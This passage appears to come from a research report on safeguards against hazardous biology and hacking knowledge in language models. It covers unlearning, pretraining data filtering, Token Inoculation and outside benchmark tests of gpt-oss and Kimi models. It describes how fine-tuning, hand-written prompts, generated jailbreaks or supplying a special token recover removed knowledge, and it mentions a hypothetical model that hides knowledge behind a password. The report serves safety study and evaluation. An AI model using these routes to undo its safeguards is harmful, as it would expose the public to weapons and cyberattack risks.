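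The average across 26 attacks also overstates the protection, because an attacker needs only the one that works best. TAR was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning that were not used in its training. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of *Deep Ignorance* because it was resource-intensive and delicate. They cite two later studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

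Later methods have improved on RMU without removing the trade-off. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a training stage that reduces how much removed knowledge returns after harmful or harmless fine-tuning, though more returns as the attacker's data contains more of the target subject. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) lowers WMDP scores more than RMU does and preserves slightly more general knowledge, but the unlearned models still score below the originals on MMLU.

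### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Another approach is to discard the weights that hold the hidden knowledge. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) reasoned that after unlearning was applied to a teacher, a student with random starting weights would copy the teacher's behavior without acquiring the knowledge still hidden in its weights.

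In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on English and Korean, and an otherwise identical one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were nearly the same. When both were later trained on Korean, the bilingual model still learned it much faster. A new model trained from scratch to imitate the English one learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did. A model can therefore behave almost as if it had never learned a subject and still retain much of what it learned.

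Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The parameter α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. More damage made the knowledge harder to restore but took more computing to repair. At its strongest, the method matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computing needed to retrain and required labels for 0.01% of the pretraining data.

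Those figures come from small models trained to forget Korean or multiplication. On WMDP, with Google's Gemma 2 2B, the method slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88%, and some competing methods matched that trade-off. The researchers attribute this partly to distilling the model on text equivalent to only 0.015% of its original training data.

Even if distillation worked as well on a flagship, it would sacrifice the main attraction of unlearning, because the developer would have to pay for most of a second pretraining run. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to the cost of training. Distillation makes more sense for the smaller, cheaper models that many companies already distil from their flagships, since the only extra step would be to unlearn the subject in the teacher first. This would protect the smaller model but leave the flagship unchanged.

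### What developers have disclosed

Developers mostly describe refusals, filters and monitoring as the safeguards for their released flagships. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast model card* (2025) describes measures to make the model refuse harmful requests and to stop users from bypassing its safeguards, and mentions that the company was exploring other measures for later models. Anthropic relied mainly on classifiers for Claude Opus 4, and Meta does not list unlearning among its training methods for Muse Glimmer. In its account of the GRAM research, Anthropic writes that companies in general limit access to dual-use knowledge with classifiers and refusal training.

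Moonshot's removal of hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training was filtering, not unlearning. Anyone can download some unlearned models, including the version of Zephyr that Łucki and colleagues attacked, but researchers made these models for experiments.

Developers' silence about unlearning is only weak evidence that nobody uses it. They don't publish every step of post-training, and one that had used unlearning on weapons knowledge might not want attackers to know. An explicit denial would be stronger evidence. Anthropic has denied using GRAM, but no major developer is known to have denied using unlearning.

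Test scores are more informative. If a company had successfully applied something like RMU to biology, its model should score not far above 25% on WMDP. In Meta's 2026 comparison, Muse Spark, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored between 88% and 91%. These results practically rule out effective unlearning as broad as Li and colleagues proposed, at least in the versions Meta tested, though companies may still have removed something much narrower, such as explicit instructions for a particular weapon.

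### Why developers may have passed it over

The best-supported reasons are that unlearning may not last and that it can damage other abilities, because a developer has given both. When Anthropic published its filtering experiment in August 2025, it wrote that existing unlearning methods can struggle to eliminate harmful content without impairing other capabilities, citing papers by Deeb and Roger and by Łucki and colleagues. Anthropic was explaining why it studied filtering, not how it had designed any particular Claude model.

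Durability matters less for a hosted model than for an open-weight one, but unlearning is not secure in hosted models either. Deeb and Roger cite work in which people broke RMU with hand-written prompts, and Łucki and colleagues cite a study in which prompts alone recovered a moderate amount of knowledge.

Unlearning damages a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects in every kind of release, including in fields beyond biology and computing. When Li and colleagues had Zephyr unlearn international and professional law, its score in jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Unlearning economics was more precise and lowered its econometrics score by about four points. The damage depends on how much the subjects overlap, and virology and computer security overlap heavily with the knowledge developers want to remove.

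Li and colleagues proposed giving the unlearned model to ordinary users and the original to vetted specialists. RMU takes little enough compute to make this possible, but the company would have to run two versions of its flagship, as with O'Brien's two-model proposal. With classifiers, a company can run one model and switch the classifiers off for approved customers, as Anthropic does.

Unlearning may therefore add little to a hosted model with good classifiers, although no developer is known to have given that reason for leaving it out. This can't explain why open-weight flagships lack unlearning, because their developers can't rely on classifiers. Unlearning could also help a hosted model when its classifiers fail, unless the attacker can recover the knowledge by prompting alone.

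### No agreed test of success

Łucki and colleagues complain that researchers lack standard measures for unlearning. The usual target, a WMDP score of 25%, is itself questionable. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a review of 128 of the benchmark's cybersecurity questions, which judged 20 of them harmless, such as which command changes a file's permissions. A model that scored 58% before unlearning should keep its ability to answer those 20 and guess the rest:

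(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 0.30

A score of 25% would therefore suggest that the model had also lost harmless knowledge, yet researchers often treat it as ideal.

Fine-tuning tests can also mislead, because a higher score on the forgotten subject may reflect a general recovery rather than hidden knowledge coming back. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), one unlearned version of Zephyr gained 16.5 points on the forgotten subject after fine-tuning, but its score on general questions also rose, from 26.3% to 54.5%. Unlearning had broken the whole model, and fine-tuning partly repaired it.

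A test like Deeb and Roger's, which tries to recover information through fine-tuning, would wrongly indicate that hazardous information was gone if the unlearning method had only hidden it in a way that fine-tuning couldn't reverse. A contributor to the discussion of *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* imagines a model that appears to have forgotten such information but recalls it when given a password.

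## Whether filtered models can still recognise and refuse harm

A model that has never seen harmful text may fail to recognise it. It might miss an insult, or answer a dangerous request because nothing in its training connected the subject with danger. Filtering would then undermine refusal training, so the model would know less but also be less likely to refuse. Experiments support this objection when the filtered material is toxic language, but much less when it is technical knowledge about weapons.

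### Meta's choice for Llama 2

Meta made a version of this argument in July 2023, when its paper *Llama 2* gave three reasons for leaving toxic text in the pretraining data. A model trained on hate speech is better at classifying it. Heavy filtering can also accidentally erase demographic groups from the data, for example when a filter for abusive words removes text that members of a minority wrote about themselves. Finally, Meta expected the chat version to learn safe behaviour from fewer examples. It reported observing this in models trained on less filtered data, but gave no figures with the claim.

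Meta accepted that this choice made the base model riskier, and said that people should deploy it only after significant safety tuning.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a different approach from Meta's, which involved removing sexual content and personal data before pretraining, then training a separate safety model and distilling its behaviour into the final model.

### Recognising toxic text and producing it

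Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested the first of Meta's reasons in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They made filtered versions of C4, a collection of web text, by removing documents that scored above a chosen threshold on an automatic toxicity classifier. For one version, they removed the least toxic documents instead. They pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version, fine-tuned it to identify toxic language, and separately measured how much toxic text it produced. The table shows the changes relative to the model trained on all of C4.

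| Documents removed | Text kept | Recognising toxicity | Producing toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the model produced about a third less toxic text but lost less than 2% of its ability to recognise toxic text.

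Accuracy fell more on difficult cases than it did on average. With the strictest filter, it fell by less than one percentage point on ToxiGen, one of the test sets, but from 84.2% to 75.6% on a set of examples designed to fool classifiers. Moderators need the most help with disguised abuse of this kind, so Meta's concern about hate speech was reasonable.

The strictest filter also removed 39% of the training text, and the model got worse at answering questions unrelated to toxicity. Having less text may therefore explain some of the model's reduced ability to recognise toxicity. It can't explain why recognition improved when the researchers removed the least toxic documents, since that also shrank the corpus.

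Longpre and colleagues tested whether models could label toxic text, not whether they would refuse a harmful request.

### Adding text from 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested something closer to Meta's claim about safety training. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up 0% to 25% of the data.

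They expected the extra toxic text to give the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. A language model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions to keep them apart, so the representations overlap. If vᵢ is the direction that represents concept i, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is its overlap with the most similar other concept:

entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

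A developer can suppress a concept without disturbing much else if it has low entanglement, meaning its internal representation overlaps little with those of other concepts. In a toy model, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. In the language models, simple classifiers applied to the internal activity also detected toxicity slightly better after the models were trained on 4chan data.

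The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. Preference training rewards the model for producing better answers. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 (lower is better) on two sets of prompts.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
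|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one before treatment and less toxic after every treatment, though ordinary fine-tuning made little difference. The benefit with steering peaked at about 10% 4chan data and then shrank. With strong steering, automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful requests for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one. Without steering, they succeeded at least 80% of the time on both.

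This is good evidence that removing all toxic text can make a small model harder to detoxify. It is weaker support for what Meta did, because Meta's classifier flagged only about 0.2% of documents in the Llama 2 data as probably toxic, while the smallest addition of 4chan data in the experiment was 5%. The approach also suits hosted models better than open-weight ones, since anyone with the weights can run the more toxic model without the steering.

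### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

A developer can also teach a model about harm without showing it the original harmful text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and had a language model rewrite many of the harmful ones. For instance, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The worst documents became essays explaining why the behaviour is harmful and dialogues in which an assistant declines a request.

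The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different data mixtures, gave them all safety training, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which can unintentionally weaken refusals. The attack success rate below is the share of harmful requests that a model complied with after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
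| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral essays added | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest documents made the model five points more compliant with harmful requests, while adding rewritten and instructional text made it much less compliant. The five-point rise is the most direct evidence for the objection, but it is small and depends on how the model behaves after further training. Before the mathematics fine-tuning, the conventionally pretrained model and the model trained with the full set of safety data both refused nearly every harmful request.

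The researchers reduced the rate to about 8% by also labelling harmful text. They scattered a warning token through harmful passages during pretraining, which taught the model to predict the token near such content. As the model wrote an answer, a search procedure discarded the continuations most likely to lead to the token. Anyone who has the weights can skip this procedure, just as they can skip steering.

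The timing of these additions also matters. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) began with safe text alone and added the rewritten and labelled text at different points. With ordinary text generation, base models were safest when this text was introduced 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and least safe when trained only on safe text. With the search procedure, introducing it from the start worked best. Models given this text later also saw less of it, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity.

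The *Deep Ignorance* filter targeted biology and left most writing about crime, abuse and violence in the corpus, so a model trained on that corpus still had plenty of material from which to learn what a harmful request looks like. This filtering is very different from that behind the safe-only model of Sam and colleagues, who treat the two as equivalent.

Attack success also measures whether a model complies with a harmful request, not how useful its answer is. An insult is harmful as soon as the model writes it, but a model that complies with a request to explain a weapon may give the attacker nothing of use if it lacks the relevant knowledge. The test still counts that attack as a success.

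### Refusing questions about a missing subject

Rathi and Radford tested the objection on technical knowledge, using their medical filters. They first checked whether a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to tell medical tokens from other text. The classifier worked almost as well on filtered models as on the unfiltered one, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

They then trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The results depended on the type of filter:

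- The model trained with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests.
- The model trained with loss masking, which leaves the medical tokens visible, refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model.
- The model trained with whole medical documents removed learned the rule poorly. It refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

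The researchers suggest that a model can refuse questions about a subject filtered out of its training data by detecting unfamiliar words. This doesn't work for toxicity, because abuse mostly uses common words, and the model has to recognise what they mean together. Their explanation would reconcile these results with the toxicity studies.

The paper doesn't explain why removing documents worked so badly, which matters because most of the filters in earlier experiments removed whole documents. A developer using such a filter would need to check that the model's refusal training still worked.

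Unfamiliarity is also a crude signal of harm. Classifiers that used the filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, both of which had been filtered out. A similar model might refuse every question about viruses but be unable to tell one about vaccine storage from one about making a virus more dangerous. Such refusals would add to what virologists already lose from filtering.

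### Token Inoculation

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, take the objection to its logical end. In their method, Token Inoculation, the developer teaches the model the hazardous knowledge and trains it to use that knowledge only after a special token. It works in four steps:

1. Software turns each sentence in a set of biology papers into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It scores the sentence by whether it is closer to writing about laboratory manipulation or to clinical writing.
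2. The developer places the special token before every sentence that scores above a threshold, about 40% of them in the main experiment. An existing model then continues pretraining on the marked papers and ordinary text.
3. Fine-tuning uses 2,000 hazardous questions. The model learns to give the hazardous answer when the token comes just before it, and to refuse some of the same questions when the token is absent.
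4. The company serves the model without the token, so hazardous questions normally get a refusal.

The idea is that a model that knows the answer can judge more precisely whether to give it. The table compares the method with ordinary refusal training and RMU unlearning on Qwen2.5-14B. The first two columns show the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly, and the last two show how often it refused when asked to write its own answer.

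| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU subjects tested | Refused WMDP questions | Refused virology questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 87.9 | 30.1 |
| Refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 | 94.7 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Token Inoculation kept 93% of the original model's score on the MMLU subjects. It can score below chance on WMDP because refusals count as incorrect answers. It was more selective than refusal training but still refused almost a third of ordinary virology questions. Results varied by model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the WMDP score fell only to 30.2%, and the MMLU score fell from 71.9% to 56.2%.

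To test their explanation, the researchers varied the share of correct answers among the hazardous examples from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. This gives the objection only moderate support for technical knowledge. All the models had learned biology in pretraining, and some then learned wrong answers, which is different from never having read about the subject. The main comparison did not include a model trained on filtered data.

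The method gives no protection once the weights are public. When the researchers had the server supply the token, the model scored 80.4% on WMDP, slightly above the original model, and refused nothing. Customers of a hosted model can't do this, and typing the token into a question made the model refuse slightly more often. But someone running their own copy can supply the token the way the server did. They could also fine-tune away the refusals without the token, and they would not need any hazardous papers because the model still has the knowledge. Lee, Han and Yun designed the method for hosted models and acknowledge that an open-weight release would need other defences.

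### Which hazards the objection applies to

The objection that filtering makes a model less able to recognise harm is strongest for toxicity, harassment and other harms that depend on how someone uses ordinary language. A model often has to recognise these itself to moderate comments, summarise an argument or reply to an angry customer well. Deleting every example from the training data is therefore a poor choice, and rewriting or labelling the examples looks better.

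A company that hosts its model can screen conversations for requests about chemical and biological weapons, which few users make, with a separate classifier. It can train the classifier on the text it removed from the main model's training data, and it already has many of the labelled examples because it needed them to build the filter. The main model also needs little technical knowledge to refuse such requests. News reports and histories can teach it that nerve agents are dangerous without explaining how to make one.

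Open-weight developers can't rely on classifiers or refusals, so poorer recognition of harm matters less for them than it seems to. Filtering is still weak against hazardous material supplied in the prompt. A filtered model might help with a hazardous paper because it can't tell how dangerous the contents are, though none of these experiments tested this.

Hacking probably falls between toxicity and biological weapons. If a developer removes security text but keeps ordinary code, the model will still recognise nearly everything in a request for an exploit, so it can't use unfamiliar words as grounds for refusal. Whether the request is harmful often depends on who owns the system, which neither the model nor a separate classifier can determine from the code.

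## Outside tests of filtered language models after release

Most of the evidence on whether filtering has reduced hazardous knowledge in released models comes from their developers. Outsiders have tested two open-weight models whose developers described filtering hazardous material, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both did well in the subjects their developers had filtered. But either might have done better without its filter, and no outsider has had an unfiltered copy for comparison.

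### gpt-oss on virology

The most useful VCT score for gpt-oss is still the 42.2% from SecureBio's tests before the release, with refusals removed and no browser. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, an introduction to the test, reports a score of 43.8% for OpenAI's o3, then the best language model on it. o3 beat 94% of the expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, because gpt-oss could attempt only the questions without images, but 42.2% gives no reason to think that gpt-oss lacks virology knowledge.

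In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that a good filter ought to remove virology text in a way that greatly lowers VCT scores. OpenAI's results showed no clear drop on VCT or any other biology test. Greenblatt guessed that the filter did very little, but still put the chance that it had a big effect at about 40%.

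One person who replied thought gpt-oss's training had focused too narrowly on public benchmarks. They wrote that it scored below o4-mini on private or unusual tests, and sometimes below Qwen models with only about 30 billion parameters. If so, the filter looks even weaker, because a less capable model should have done worse than o4-mini at biology even without filtering. However, narrow training might also have inflated the biology scores. Greenblatt replied that many competing open models were probably trained for benchmarks too.

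In another reply, someone with laboratory experience pointed out that VCT covers only some of the skills biological work requires. Much of the rest, such as how to hold a pipette without contaminating a sample, is hard to write down. A filter can't remove skills that were never in the training text, and a high VCT score doesn't show that a model can teach them.

The main published attempt to make gpt-oss more dangerous in biology is still OpenAI's own fine-tuning, whose method METR (2025) reviewed. Wallace and colleagues note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, but there is no well-known outside attempt to restore what the gpt-oss filter removed.

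### Biology tests by a rival developer

In November 2026, the company Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, and published a broader comparison in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Reflection ran 13 open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3, on four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. Each model took every test three times, without tools. On three of the tests, a model had to select all the correct statements, and no incorrect ones, from a list of four to ten, so guessing rarely worked. The fourth, World-Class Biology, required written answers, which three language models graded.

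| Test | Human experts | Kimi K3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 47.9% | 37.9% |
| VCT, text only | 21.1% | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 60.0% | 61.0% |

The expert figures are rough guides, since some of the experts answered only questions in their own fields.

All 13 models scored at least 48.3% on the human pathogen test, which covers laboratory work with viruses that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons. The released version of gpt-oss therefore scored at least 17 points above the expert figure, without a browser or any further training.

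It may know more than its score suggests, because Reflection left refusals in place and counted them as wrong answers on this test. On a separate set of 398 high-risk biology requests, gpt-oss refused 61.3%, Muse Glimmer 77.1% and Beam 64.6%, while none of the other ten models refused more than 35.9%. In SecureBio's pathogen and molecular biology tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. A tester who did not account for refusals could easily mistake a model that often refuses for a filtered one. Leaving out the refused questions only partly solves this, because each model then answers a different set.

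Reflection also ran a small trial in which twenty people with no scientific education had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical pandemic influenza virus. Half used Kimi K3 and half used an early version of Beam. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. Kimi K3's average was higher, 6.6 against 0.4, but one participant accounted for about 85% of its total. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial had no group working without a model, so it could not directly measure how much the models helped, but the many zeros suggest that novices can't easily produce a workable plan even with a model that gets expert-level test scores.

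### Predicting the score of an unfiltered gpt-oss

A filtered model may score low on a hazard test only because it is weak at everything, and it can score high even if filtering lowered its score. Without an unfiltered version to compare it with, a tester can try to use the model's general ability to predict what that version would score.

The simplest way is to take another model for comparison and assume that virology scores rise in proportion to scores on some other test:

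expected VCT score = comparison model's VCT score × (filtered model's other score / comparison model's other score)

DeepSeek R1-0528, which scored 40.7% on VCT, is a convenient comparison for gpt-oss because SecureBio tested both without a browser. NIST lists other scores for both models in its evaluation of a third, Kimi K2 Thinking. Applying the formula to four of them gives very different answers:

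| Other test | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Expected VCT score for gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 85.5% | 89.0% | 39.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 42.6% | 44.6% | 38.9% |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 42.2% | 36.0% | 47.7% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 49.5% | 35.5% | 56.8% |

On virology, gpt-oss scored 42.2%. That is about three points higher than its general knowledge or software repair scores would predict, so those comparisons show no sign of a filter. But it is 14.6 points lower than its Cybench score would predict, as if a filter had removed about a quarter of the expected score.

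General knowledge, as measured by MMLU-Pro, seems a more sensible basis than hacking tests for predicting a virology score. But VCT questions also require reasoning, at which gpt-oss is relatively strong, so a prediction based on MMLU-Pro may be too low. A prediction based on the hacking tests is probably too high. OpenAI filtered biology data but not hacking data, so a filter could explain why gpt-oss is well ahead of R1 on hacking but about level with it on virology. OpenAI's emphasis on code in the training data could also explain the difference.

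Using one comparison model is also risky. A careful tester would collect many unfiltered models and fit a line:

expected hazard score = a + b × general ability

The models' scatter around the line would show how large a shortfall has to be to be meaningful. Reflection's results suggest that the scatter is wide. Beam and another model, Inkling 1T, both scored 1.07 times as high on VCT as on molecular biology. At that ratio, Kimi K3's molecular biology score of 59.3% would imply about 63.5% on VCT, but it scored 50.5%, 13 points less.

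Moonshot has not described a biology filter for Kimi K3. The model may have an undisclosed one, but more likely models differ this much for ordinary reasons, such as which papers their developers happened to collect. Sampling error on 107 questions adds about five points of uncertainty. A filter that halved a model's VCT score would probably still be detectable despite this variation, but one that cut the score by a tenth would not.

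More data would narrow the uncertainty. SecureBio publishes a dashboard of scores from more than three years of models by nine companies, all tested in the same way. The dashboard includes an overall biology index, built with the same method as a widely used index of general AI ability. A tester could plot one index against the other and look for models whose biology scores fall below the trend. But if many of the models had been filtered, the trend would be too low and would hide the effect. A biology filter could also lower the general index slightly, because general tests include some biology.

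### Kimi K3, before the security removal

Constantin reported the removal of security material for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot made no such claim about K3, so K3's hacking scores are the obvious baseline for comparison. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, jointly tested K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights.

CAISI (2026) describes two tests. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It gives partial credit for each stage of an attack, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours.

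| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run arbitrary code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only a few of their tests, and they called the results preliminary.

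The security company Irregular tested K3 on its own servers and was more impressed. According to its report, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 was the first open-weight model it had tested that solved any of its multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on them. K3 solved none of the harder tasks, which involve finding flaws in real systems. Irregular thought K3 was closer to the best closed models in security knowledge than in working reliably through a long attack. If so, removing security documents from the training data would do little to change the main limit on K3's hacking, which is its reliability.

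K3 also shows why low scores are not enough to infer that a developer filtered its training data. It was close to leading models on general benchmarks but far behind them on exploits, as a model with a hacking filter should be. The Decoder suggests another explanation, based on the US accusation that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained plenty of programming but little about exploits. K3's training data would then have lacked hacking material even if Moonshot filtered nothing. The accusation is disputed, so this explanation is uncertain.

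### Kimi K3.1 Pro, after the removal

The best outside test of K3.1 Pro since its weights were released is AISI's comparison with Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, which had stronger defences than earlier ones. AISI reports that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes one test network that represented a small company, with up-to-date antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods switched off. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and K3.1 Pro as Moonshot serves it to customers. K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42.

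The result doesn't show whether removing the security material made a difference, because AISI had no version of the model trained with that material. K3 isn't a suitable substitute, because Moonshot AI used much more computing power to post-train K3.1 Pro, and there is no figure from the new networks to compare with K3's 17 steps.

K3.1 Pro's general ability doesn't show whether the removal worked either. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the model ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an overall index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A model that strong might be expected to hack better than Mythos 5, a closed model from June, so only matching it would suggest that the removal worked. But Mythos 5 was among the best hacking models of its time, so matching it four months later is not a poor result.

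AISI's July estimate that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking gives another rough prediction. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro to customers about four months after Mythos 5, and released its weights a few weeks later. The removal therefore did not put the model noticeably behind the trend, though without it the model might have been ahead.

### Which claims outsiders have tested

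The outside results bear on some of the developers' claims much more than on others:

| Claim | Outside evidence |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss is not far ahead of other open models in biology | SecureBio's tests with OpenAI put it close to DeepSeek R1 on VCT |
| OpenAI's filter reduced hazardous knowledge in gpt-oss | No clear drop in scores, but no measurement of the filter's effect |
| K3.1 Pro's hacking ability stays at least three months behind closed models | AISI's results broadly agree |
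| Removing security material lowered K3.1 Pro's exploit score from 90.5% to 81.0% | Outsiders can't check this because Moonshot did not publish the other version |

AISI also could not test whether the effects of filtering last after fine-tuning, because it used K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service, where it could not fine-tune the model. Outside researchers have tested this on the DNA model Evo 2, which they fine-tuned specifically to restore what its filter had removed.

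Meta credits filtering with part of Muse Spark's safety. Vals AI publishes scores on BioMysteryBench, a test of ordinary biology that measures how well a model can analyse real biological data with the labels removed. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 64.8%, between Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 60.0% and Mistral Large 4 at 67.0%. If the model inherited the filter that Meta described in April, the filter does not seem to have left it unusually weak at legitimate biological work. The test doesn't cover hazardous knowledge, and skill at one kind of biology can be a poor guide to skill at another. Beam, for example, had the highest score of the 13 models on the human pathogen test but scored only 42.6% on BioMysteryBench.

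## How a claim about filtered data could be verified

Developers publish so little about their filters that outsiders have had to infer the filters' effect from capability scores. A developer could truthfully write "we filtered the pretraining data for CBRN content" whether the filter removed a few hundred weapons manuals or a tenth of the corpus, and even if it missed half of the content it targeted. Someone reading a model card can't tell these cases apart, or even confirm that the developer ran a filter at all.

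### Why developers keep quiet

Stella Biderman, executive director of EleutherAI, says AI companies hide the details of pretraining for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright (Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*). "They are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything," she said of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

A developer could publish the share of text it removed, and how much hazardous text the filter missed, without naming a single website. A competitor would learn little from knowing, for example, that a company had dropped 3% of its documents. Naming sources is riskier, because companies regard their choice of data as an advantage over rivals and a list of sources could help copyright holders sue. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

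Security is a better reason to withhold some details. A published classifier would let an attacker work out which documents it misses, and the removed documents would provide a ready-made training set for undoing the filter's effects. O'Brien and colleagues kept theirs private.

Biderman was most annoyed by the argument that the data is too large for anyone to know what it contains, which Biderman associated with OpenAI in particular. *Deep Ignorance* was partly meant to refute this argument, and it showed that searching a huge corpus takes few resources. The researchers never measured their filter's accuracy on the real training data because finding out what the search missed would take far more.

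### Publishing the corpus

If a developer publishes its training data, anyone with enough storage and computing power can run their own classifier over it and count the hazardous documents that remain. EleutherAI published the training data for its *Deep Ignorance* models. For its older Pythia models, it also published the exact order of the training text.

Few developers publish this much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, so full publication is possible for a national project, but it would be much harder for a company with licensed or legally disputed text.

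Even a published corpus doesn't prove that the developer trained on that corpus and nothing else.

### Membership inference

A verifier who suspects that a particular virology paper got past the filter can use membership inference to try to tell from the model's predictions whether the paper was in its training data. Models tend to assign slightly higher probabilities to text they were trained on. The verifier needs the paper and the probabilities the model assigns to the paper's words. Anyone can get those probabilities from an open-weight model, but a company may not reveal them for a model it hosts.

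A model may also predict a text well simply because the text is predictable. The strongest methods correct for this by training many reference models in the same way as the target, some with the document and some without, and checking which group the target resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 such models to test this approach in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Their score is the probability that the method rates a random training document as more likely to have been in the training data than a random excluded document, so guessing would score 0.5.

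With 128 reference models per target and ordinary training, the score never reached 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest target, which had about a billion parameters. Methods that use less computation because they have no reference models often do no better than guessing. Some earlier papers reported scores of about 0.8, but they compared older text with text written after the model's training ended, so their methods may have detected only the difference in dates. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey, also finds that these methods have had limited success against pretrained models.

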